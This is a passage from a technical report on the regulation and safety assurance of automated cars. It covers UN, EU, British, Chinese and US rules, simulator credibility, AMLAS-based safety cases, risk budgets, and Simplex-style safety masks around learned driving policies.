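The rules also require that the car's driving not cause a collision, and that the car aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. It must detect and respond to relevant objects and obey traffic rules. It must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, as Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, notes in its comments on the draft.

The ban on causing collisions resembles legal safety, but the remaining requirements cover more. A car that keeps making fail-safe stops in the middle lane could be legally safe and still fail the requirement on traffic disruption. A mask that only returns "no safe action" does not help make an unavoidable crash less severe.

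The rules set no numerical limit on crashes and don't define a set of measured results that counts as a pass. Sidley writes that the draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The draft does contain some technical figures. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in an annex table on fallback manoeuvres. Braking at this rate from 30 metres per second takes 112.5 metres, so a mask that relied on such a gentle fail-safe manoeuvre would need larger gaps than one that assumes 6 metres per second squared.

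### What the draft guidance adds

A separate guidance document sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples of how to apply it, and adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists simulation credibility, safety cases and confirmatory tests among its topics. The guidance was on the UN forum's agenda in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a possible vote in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 could therefore be in force for about two months before its official guidance exists.

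Confirmatory tests let an authority check the manufacturer's claims for itself. Under a proposed explanation from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors choose scenarios using the system description, the ODD and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation. For the masked car, an assessor who reads that the mask assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared could ask for a test on a wet track, which a published list of tests would not prompt them to do.

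Regulation No. 185 still has drafting problems. A British paper from September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements have no matching assessment method and some assessment methods have no matching requirement.

In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider separate provisions for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports Japan's concern that outsiders can't see how such a model reaches a decision, which makes accidents hard to reproduce and explain. These systems are also harder to mask, because the safety function needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never output them. If it doesn't, the manufacturer would have to add a second perception system for the mask, and the safety argument would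 depend on that system.

### The competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, an automated car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules don't specify how to measure this. A British proposal for the guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determined and applied the benchmark. The proposal mentions both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches.

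A reference driver can be a simple mathematical model. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when a vehicle cuts in ahead at 20. The reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres during the reaction and by another 7.1 while the driver brakes down to the other vehicle's speed:

$$10 \times 0.75 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 14.6 \text{ metres}$$

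The reference driver avoids a collision if the other vehicle leaves a gap of at least 15 metres, so the automated car would have to do so too. If the car responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 10.3 metres and passes. If its perception takes a second to recognise the cut-in, it needs 18.3 metres and hits some vehicles that the reference driver would have avoided.

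The theorem might still hold for the slower car. Under legal safety, a driver who cuts in at 16 metres with such a large difference in speed has broken the theorem's assumptions, so the collision doesn't violate the guarantee. The benchmark still treats the collision as a failure, because a competent driver would have prevented it. It therefore limits how much of the traffic a manufacturer can exclude from its proof.

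Reaction times don't measure how "careful" a driver is. A careful driver might have seen the other vehicle drifting towards the line and slowed down earlier. A behaviour-based approach could include such habits, for example by requiring the car to leave more room near a slip road. That is closer to what people mean by good driving, but somebody has to write down the habits and decide which ones matter.

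The benchmark is also stricter than a comparison with average crash rates, like those in the fleet studies, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, a car that crashes 30 percent less often than the average would still crash more often than a careful driver. The EU regulation is less strict. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

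### What makes a simulator credible

A manufacturer can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before approval, so much of the evidence will come from simulation. The EU regulation has a chapter on the credibility of virtual toolchains, the programs and models that together produce a simulated test. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, has an annex on the same principles. That regulation applies to driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible.

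The EU text names five properties of a credible toolchain. The manufacturer must explain what the toolchain can simulate (capability), how closely the results match measurements (accuracy), whether the data and algorithms are sound (correctness), what training users need (usability) and whether the toolchain suits the system and conditions under test (fitness for purpose). The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on the assessment.

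In practice, much of the work consists of three checks. For the stopping-distance mask, they could look like this:

1. Verification tests whether the program solves its own equations correctly. Engineers can halve the time step and see whether the simulated car still stops in the same place.
2. A sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that matter most. At 30 metres per second, a brake delay of half a second adds 15 metres to the stopping distance, and so does a drop in braking from 6 to 5 metres per second squared. A position error of 0.1 metres adds only 0.1 metres. The engineers should therefore put most of their effort into measuring the brakes.
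3. Validation compares the simulation with real measurements. The engineers brake a real car on a track under the same conditions and compare the stopping distances.

The acceptable error in a simulation depends on the margin that the simulation is supposed to confirm. In the earlier example, the masked car started braking 80 metres from the lorry and stopped in 75, with 5 metres to spare. If the real car needed 82 metres, 9 percent more, it would hit the lorry at almost 5 metres per second (17 kilometres per hour). The same error may be acceptable in a study of traffic flow. A fixed limit such as 10 percent would be too loose for the lorry example and needlessly strict for some other uses.

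Such a check would probably have revealed the late response of the truck whose braking filter worked in simulation but failed on the road.

Validation becomes harder when the simulation includes other drivers. Engineers can repeat a braking test twenty times, but they can't have drivers on a motorway repeat a cut-in. A toolchain may therefore be credible for simulating the car's own movements but much less credible for estimating its crash rate in traffic, so a manufacturer should claim credibility separately for each use.

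The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, objects that the UN provisions on simulation are too prescriptive. The provisions cover even the qualifications of individual staff, and the Alliance would rather authorities examined the simulation results. It also complains that the rules don't define how much validation is sufficient. The second complaint is fair, though the braking example suggests that no single threshold would work for every claim.

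### Duties after approval

After approval, the UN rules still require the manufacturer to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with reports on serious events and send regular summaries of longer trends. The recorder supplies data for this reporting. The May 2026 proposal would require it to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

Reporting is particularly important for a masked policy because real traffic shows whether the proof's assumptions hold. A manufacturer that looks only at crashes would miss cases where a lead vehicle brakes harder than the mask assumes but no collision results.

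In an October 2026 paper, the European Commission discussed indicators that give such early warnings. The researchers tested them on American recordings of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that comparing the distances in a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving would correctly identify the crash about 88 percent of the time. The time to collision scored 0.832.

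A mask already calculates similar distances at every step, so recording them would take little extra work. But normal driving is far more common than crashes, so an indicator with these scores would still raise many false alarms. The data also come from human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster might keep a shorter distance without the same risk.

Consumer Reports wants reports to include the number of miles driven, since a crash count alone isn't enough to judge how safe a system is. It also wants them to include whether the car had left its ODD, whether a system had failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. In the Austin school bus case, the last item would have pointed to the remote assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears too many reports of trivial events. It notes that the draft counts any injury that needs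 "medical attention", which could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It also warns that minor sensor damage could make a car undrivable, so a small bump would become reportable because the car had to be towed.

### The European Union, Great Britain and China

Manufacturers have been able to get EU approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but the small-series scheme limits them to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepared for lifting this limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

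The parking rules show when regulators are willing to set an absolute requirement. The car may drive at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and it must avoid all collisions with people or objects that cross or block its path in the direction of travel. Testers take the smallest object the system can detect and place it behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in a parking space. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in less than 6 metres from 30 kilometres per hour, compared with 75 metres from motorway speed. A mask can therefore plausibly guarantee much more in a car park than in motorway traffic.

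Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The government must publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether a car meets these requirements, which was still in draft in 2026. Under the Act, the principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these cars.

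Probabilistic guarantees fit the British wording better than the UN requirement to obey traffic rules, because the British wording allows for a small risk of violations. A shield that limits the probability of an illegal manoeuvre to one in a million per trip could at least be part of an argument under the Act. The second aim, safer roads overall, depends on how many people use the cars and what they would have driven otherwise, so no proof about a single vehicle can address it.

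China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told the UN group that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

### The position in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator NHTSA intervenes mainly when it finds a violation or a defect. The law requires these standards to be objective, and a safety case that rests on argument and judgement is hard to turn into an objective standard. The United States supported the UN rules, but the law firm Sidley expects that it will almost certainly not copy their text into its own regulations.

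NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and testing methods. Companies must already report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. For now, a company does not need federal approval of its safety case before it puts a car with a masked policy on the road, though states have their own rules.

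Consumer Reports considers this too weak. It argues that if NHTSA adopts safety cases, someone independent must assess them, because otherwise they become a formality in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also insists that manufacturers still comply with existing vehicle standards.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that NHTSA has no legal authority to approve vehicles in advance and that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN rules. It would accept document checks and audits. It also wants companies to be able to use internal reviewers who are separate from the development team, as ISO 26262 allows.

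Part of this dispute may be easier to settle for a mask than for other software, because an outside reviewer with a proof checker can confirm a theorem without trusting the company. Checking the premises is harder, because the company holds the brake tests and the records of perception errors. An internal reviewer can see all of this data but has less freedom to reject the product.

### Is "unreasonable risk" definite enough?

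Consumer Reports and the Alliance agree that the "competent and careful" benchmark is too vague to enforce. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to add objective criteria if it ever uses the benchmark. The Alliance thinks it is too early to write the benchmark into law, and quotes a 2025 NHTSA statement that the data and methods for such performance standards don't exist yet. Until they do, the Alliance wants to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk.

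The Alliance mainly argues that some collisions are unavoidable. Under the UN text, the car "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance calls an unachievable standard given hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. The word "cause" already excludes many of these cases, but the Alliance's objection is reasonable for the others. For example, if a lorry hides a pedestrian until the last moment, investigators could reasonably disagree about who caused the crash.

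UNECE Regulation No. 171 uses three phrases for different kinds of requirement. "The system shall" introduces a requirement that the system must always meet. "Shall aim to" applies where circumstances may prevent success, and "shall be designed to" applies where inspectors can check the design more easily than the performance. An action mask could meet a "shall be designed to" requirement with a proof and a code inspection. To meet a "the system shall" requirement, the whole car has to succeed in every relevant test.

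"Unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than careful driving. The phrase is part of the definition of vehicle safety in American law, so courts and regulators know it well. But Consumer Reports points out that NHTSA mostly decides what counts as unreasonable when it investigates defects and violations. By then the cars are on the road, so the standard is little help to an engineer who has to choose a mask's safety margin beforehand.

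The EU's definition is more definite because it compares the car with a manually driven vehicle, but it can still be disputed because it refers to the overall level of risk. An automated fleet could have half as many crashes as human drivers but twice as many with cyclists. It would seem to meet the definition because its overall risk is lower, yet many people would call the risk to cyclists unreasonable. A mask can produce this pattern if it protects the car well against other vehicles but the car's perception often misses bicycles.

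The Alliance also complains that manufacturers must cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough. It calls this an infinite test space. A proof has an advantage over testing here because it covers infinitely many situations at once. The manufacturer still has to argue that the model includes everything foreseeable, but it can do this by defending a few assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers. A regulator can use data to dispute each assumption.

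The UN negotiators plan to continue the discussion in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Their agenda, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the assessment of hazards that arise without a fault, the "competent and careful" benchmark and end-to-end systems.

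## Building a safety argument for a masked policy

Regulators want a safety case, but the manufacturer has to work out the argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is one method for doing this for learned components. It guides a team through developing a single component and building an argument that the component meets its safety requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a network that detects stop signs in camera images.

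### The six stages of AMLAS

1. **Scoping.** Engineers determine what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1 percent of frames.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into measures that suit machine learning, such as a minimum score on a standard test for object detectors. The network must reach that score in rain, fog and glare too.
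3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects the training and test data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, somebody has to remove the signs that British roads don't have.
4. **Learning.** The developers train several networks, test them, pick one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** The chosen network faces data that the developers have never used, with extra hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog.
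6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the network still meets its requirements on the car's own computer, which may need a compressed and less accurate version. It also plans how to monitor the network in use.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The stop-sign figures make sense only as part of a larger system. At 20 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1 percent per frame would produce a phantom stop sign every five seconds on average, so other software has to compare several frames before the car brakes. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS covers only the component, and they advise combining it with guidance on the whole vehicle, such as ISO 21448. They also write that AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples.

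### AMLAS-RL and the wheeled vehicle

A driving policy learns from the results of its own actions, so there is no labelled data set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method to this case as AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages, but stage 3 now produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan. The four data properties now apply to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the vehicle's movements accurately.

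Their example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. Its surroundings contain one obstacle and eight zones that could damage the goods. Stage 1 sets three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60 percent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions.

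In stage 2, the developers adopt these unchanged because the policy controls the whole vehicle. They plan the tests in stage 3. In stage 4, they train a network with a reward for approaching the goal and penalties for collisions and unsafe zones. They then test it on 1,000 random missions.

In stage 5, the verification team runs 500 random missions and another 250 that start 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 runs to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, which a model checker analyses.

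| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers' test | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3, and they describe stage 6 without carrying it out. The separate verification plan was useful because the developers' random tests had not revealed the weakness.

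The passes are less convincing than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 percent would reach the required 60 percent in a test of 1,000 missions about one time in four. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests report an average, which can hide some very long stays. The formulas printed for the model checker also swap the labels for "goal" and "collision", so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 percent of missions. The results suggest that the software used the right labels, but a model checker cannot detect that a formula states the wrong requirement.

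A 10 percent limit on collisions per trip is fine for a demonstration, but at that rate a commuter who makes two trips a day would crash every five days on average. At the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, the risk on a ten-mile trip is more than 3,000 times lower.

Imrie and colleagues' vehicle has no mask, though they mention overriding dangerous actions as a possible repair if the vehicle fails in stage 6. The motorway car has a mask from the start, which changes stage 2. The team can assign collision avoidance to the mask and the perception network, leaving the policy with requirements such as smooth driving and few interventions.

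### A worked argument for the motorway car

Suppose the manufacturer claims that the car poses no unreasonable risk on dry three-lane motorways in daylight, at up to 30 metres per second. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) also ties its top claim to a stated ODD. Six smaller claims could support the manufacturer's claim.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems. If the claim is that the car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared, a measured stop at 5 is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. Learning that every brake test used new tyres is an undercutting defeater, because the brakes may still be good enough but the tests no longer show that they are.

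| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints cover the hazards | A hazard analysis that links every hazard to a constraint or another safety measure, checked against crash records | A near miss of a kind the analysis left out, such as a ladder lying in the lane |
| The mask enforces the constraints | A computer-checked proof, code inspection, and tests that feed the mask deliberately bad proposals | One executed action that the mask had forbidden, or a route to the brakes that bypasses the mask |
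| The model is conformant | Brake tests with worn tyres and full loads, and recorded traffic that stays within the assumed limits | A stop weaker than the model assumes, or a driver ahead who brakes harder |
| Perception is good enough | Miss rates and position errors for each type of vehicle, measured on data the developers never used | A type of trailer that the network misses in frame after frame |
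| A fail-safe manoeuvre always exists | A proof that every allowed action leaves one available, and tests with failed sensors and computers | A logged moment with no verified manoeuvre, or a single fault that disables both the mask and the brakes |
| The company monitors the cars in use | Alarm limits for each assumption, and a team with the authority to ground the fleet | A serious incident that the company learns about from the police |

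The proof mainly supports the second and fifth claims. It can't support the first, because a theorem can only include hazards that someone has already identified.

The claims also depend on each other. Excluding rain from the ODD doesn't remove the problem of weaker braking, because rain can start in the middle of a drive. The car then has to leave the motorway or stop on a wet road, where it needs more room. The fail-safe manoeuvre must therefore work outside the ODD, and the mask has to keep the larger gap even while the road is still dry.

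### A risk budget for the premises

Let *H* be the event that the car causes harm during an hour of driving, and let *A* be the event that every premise of the proof holds throughout that hour. Harm happens either while some premise is false or while all of them are true, so

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and not } A) + P(H \text{ and } A) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(H \mid A)$$

For the hazards it covers, the proof sets the last term to zero. What remains is the probability that some premise fails, which is at most the sum of the probabilities for each premise:

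$$P(\text{not } A) \le \sum_i P(\text{premise } i \text{ fails})$$

This holds even if the failures are linked, for instance because fog impairs the cameras and also makes other drivers behave oddly.

Suppose the company decides that 10 collisions per million hours is acceptable. Both this figure and the way the table divides it are illustrative. The last column shows what happens if one of the perception figures is weak.

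| Source of risk | Budget per million hours | With weak perception |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard missing from the constraints | 2 | 2 |
| A fault in the mask | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brakes or drivers outside the model | 3 | 3 |
| Perception error beyond the assumed limits | 3 | 200 |
| No fail-safe manoeuvre available | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Covered hazards while all premises hold | 0 | 0 |
| Known hazards the proof doesn't cover | 1 | 1 |
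| Total | 10 | 207 |

The figure of 200 assumes that, 20 times an hour, the mask's decision depends on seeing one particular vehicle, and that the detector misses that vehicle only once in 100,000 cases. That makes 200 misses per million hours, 20 times the whole budget. Even a perfect mask and perfect brakes would hardly reduce the total.

To stay within its share of 3, the detector can miss at most one vehicle in about 6.7 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 20 million such situations without a miss, which is a million hours of driving.

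The bound is pessimistic because it counts every miss as a collision. The policy may not select a lane change at that moment, or the other driver may brake. If only one miss in 100 ends in a collision, the 200 falls to 2 and the car is back within its budget. But the company then needs evidence about the policy, which the original argument did not require, because the one-in-100 figure depends on how often the policy moves into spaces that look empty. Retraining the network can change that figure each time.

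Monitoring helps the company find out whether the numbers in the table are right. It has no line of its own because it doesn't prevent a collision in the hour the collision happens.

### A simple checker around an untrusted policy

In runtime assurance, a small, verified program supervises a complex one during operation. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the motorway car, these correspond to the policy, the fail-safe manoeuvre and the mask. The main difference is that a Simplex monitor hands over control completely, while a mask lets the policy keep driving with the remaining actions.

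Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update them while the equipment was running. Similarly, a team can retrain a masked policy without repeating the proof.

The checker can also be fast if most of the work happens beforehand. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system for mobile robots. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, a small fraction of the time the motorway filter needs to predict all reachable positions. However, the untrusted controller may operate only inside the region the designers have certified for the safe controller. If their estimate of that region is too cautious, the safe controller takes over more often than necessary.

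*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) is useful for deciding how far the policy itself can go unassured. It covers systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Its example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. One channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, the other is simple, hard-wired equipment, and either can shut down the reactor.

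If two ordinary programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, it is wrong to claim that both fail together only once in a million. Some situations are simply difficult, and a situation that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the other. But the simple channel may be so simple that it contains no dangerous design fault at all. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

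$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the simple channel is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, and the difficulty of a particular situation can't change that. The product assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Engineers don't know the two probabilities exactly, and their estimates may depend on each other, so Littlewood and Rushby also derive a cautious way to combine the estimates.

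For the car, the policy therefore matters whenever the mask might have a dangerous fault. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in one critical situation in 1,000, and engineers see a one-in-1,000 chance that the mask has a dangerous fault. The bound is then one failure in a million situations. At 20 situations an hour, that allows 20 collisions per million hours, twice the total budget. The bound pessimistically assumes that a faulty mask never catches a bad proposal, but the 0.1 in the table still needs stronger evidence than these two figures.

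In the lane-changing experiment, networks trained with a mask and tested without it crashed roughly 20 to 30 times as often as networks trained without one. If those crash rates are used as estimates of $p_A$, training without the mask improves the bound by the same factor, which strengthens the case for training without it in a simulator.

### Common causes of failure

The two-channel argument holds only if either channel can keep the car safe on its own. If the camera software misses a motorcycle, both channels receive the same wrong state, and even a well-trained policy can't make up for the error.

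Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The aircraft's software used a poor method to reject false spikes in angle-of-attack data, and that piece of software had no independent backup. Sensor processing can therefore be a single point of failure even when the rest of the system has backups.

More sensors help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. But one vehicle in 100 might have a shape that all five fail to recognise, perhaps because their networks were trained on the same pictures. The car would then still miss that one vehicle in 100 no matter how many sensors of this kind the company added.

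Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the checker a different type of input and a separate computer. In the motorway car, the mask could use radar while the policy relies mainly on cameras. They also advise keeping machine learning out of the checker, since the checker needs more assurance than the component it supervises. This is easy for the rule that calculates stopping distances but much harder for the perception that supplies the measured distances, because hardly any conventional software can reliably recognise a stopped lorry in a camera image.

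Shared assumptions, such as the same braking value used in both the mask and the simulator, are harder to spot than shared hardware. Having an independent team measure the brakes would protect against them better than adding a second computer.

### Hazards created by the mask

An unnecessary shutdown of a nuclear reactor is expensive but leaves it in a safe state, whereas a car travelling at 30 metres per second has no such state. Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary activations as a separate type of failure, which a second channel can make more frequent. Bloomfield and colleagues include guards that intervene unnecessarily among the defeaters of their own design.

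Suppose the perception software reports a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead when the road is empty. The mask now permits only full braking at 6 metres per second squared. Another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. When the driver starts braking, the gap has shrunk to about 23 metres and the following car is 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour) faster. It hits the car in front at that speed difference, about four seconds after the braking began.

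If the phantom lorry disappears after one second and the car stops braking, the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by only about 9 metres and nobody crashes. The designers could require the lorry to appear in several frames before the mask reacts. But when the lorry is real, the car travels another 15 metres for every half-second the mask waits, so the mask would always need a larger gap ahead. The designers have to balance the risk of being hit from behind after braking for a phantom against the risk of hitting a real lorry, and the theorem covers only the second.

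If phantom braking happens once in 10,000 hours and one case in ten leads to a rear-end collision, the resulting 10 collisions per million hours would use up the entire budget, even though the mask met its specification each time.

A less dramatic side effect is chattering, in which the system switches rapidly back and forth. Jäger and colleagues note that this can happen when safety filters recalculate the best command at every step. Passengers would feel repeated jabs at the brakes, and a driver behind would find the car hard to predict.

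A mask can also keep the car safe at each moment and still lead to a dangerous situation later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check local matters, such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. If dense traffic makes the mask block every move to the right, an electric car could miss its last charging stop and run out of power in the middle lane, even though the mask was correct to block each move.

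The team has to simulate the whole car among drivers who react to it, because testing the mask alone won't reveal these hazards. It also has to count hard braking when there is no real obstacle as a safety result. Human drivers are a useful comparison because they also occasionally brake for shadows.

### The doubt that remains

Burton, a co-author of AMLAS-RL and formerly a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, argues in a blog post that a perfect assurance argument is never possible at design time. Field monitoring is needed to find weaknesses in the trained function and wrong assumptions about its surroundings. Ideally, a company would give the function more responsibility for safety only as the evidence improves. For the motorway car, this could mean starting with large gaps and quiet roads. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti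 (2025) still see gaps in assurance compared with conventional safety-critical systems, and expect a combination of new methods to close them only partly.

This doubt is different from the risks in the budget. The budget might allow 2 collisions per million hours for missing hazards, but that estimate could be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that the team has overlooked a hazard that causes 1,000 collisions per million hours, the expected rate rises by 10 collisions per million hours, as much as the whole budget.

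Doubts about separate claims also add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It had seven independent components that all had to be true, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each. For the six claims about the car, the same calculation requires 99.2 percent confidence in each. Few engineers could defend that figure for the claim that the constraints cover the hazards. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible figures on confidence, though they thought the attempt improved the argument. They also note that several independent arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

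One reply to Burton is to make the argument as strict as possible and look for the doubt in its premises. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires every reasoning step to be deductive and the team to search thoroughly for defeaters. This suits a masked policy well, because much of its argument is already deductive. The search can still miss a defeater that nobody thought of, and counting the resolved defeaters doesn't solve this. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, a score such as "eight out of ten" doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

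Another reply is that the car doesn't need a perfect safety argument beforehand if a checker can catch surprises on the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance for this reason. The checker can catch surprises in the policy, but it does not catch those in the brakes or perception, so Burton's point still applies to the argument's premises.

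The methods are also new. The SCSC, a professional network for safety engineers, includes advice on reinforcement learning in its objectives for autonomous systems but describes these objectives as not yet "proven through use" (SCSC, 2022). Paterson and colleagues still regard the choice of precise safety measures for learned components as an open question.

Wagner and Carlan accept that a company can't prove in advance that it has met its risk target. They would allow deployment based on careful engineering, testing and a good safety culture, if the company keeps checking its claims afterwards. The checks use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim may have become false. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes, and leading indicators count earlier signs, such as perception failures.

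A fleet of 1,000 motorway cars, each driving ten hours a day, takes 100 days to cover a million hours. If the true collision rate were 20 per million hours instead of the permitted 10, the company would need about three months of crash data to be reasonably sure that the rate was too high. With the weak detector from the budget, the same fleet would miss about two vehicles a day, so the company could notice the problem within a week by counting missed vehicles instead. To count them, it would have to fit the cars with a second kind of sensor, because a camera system keeps no record of the vehicles it fails to see.
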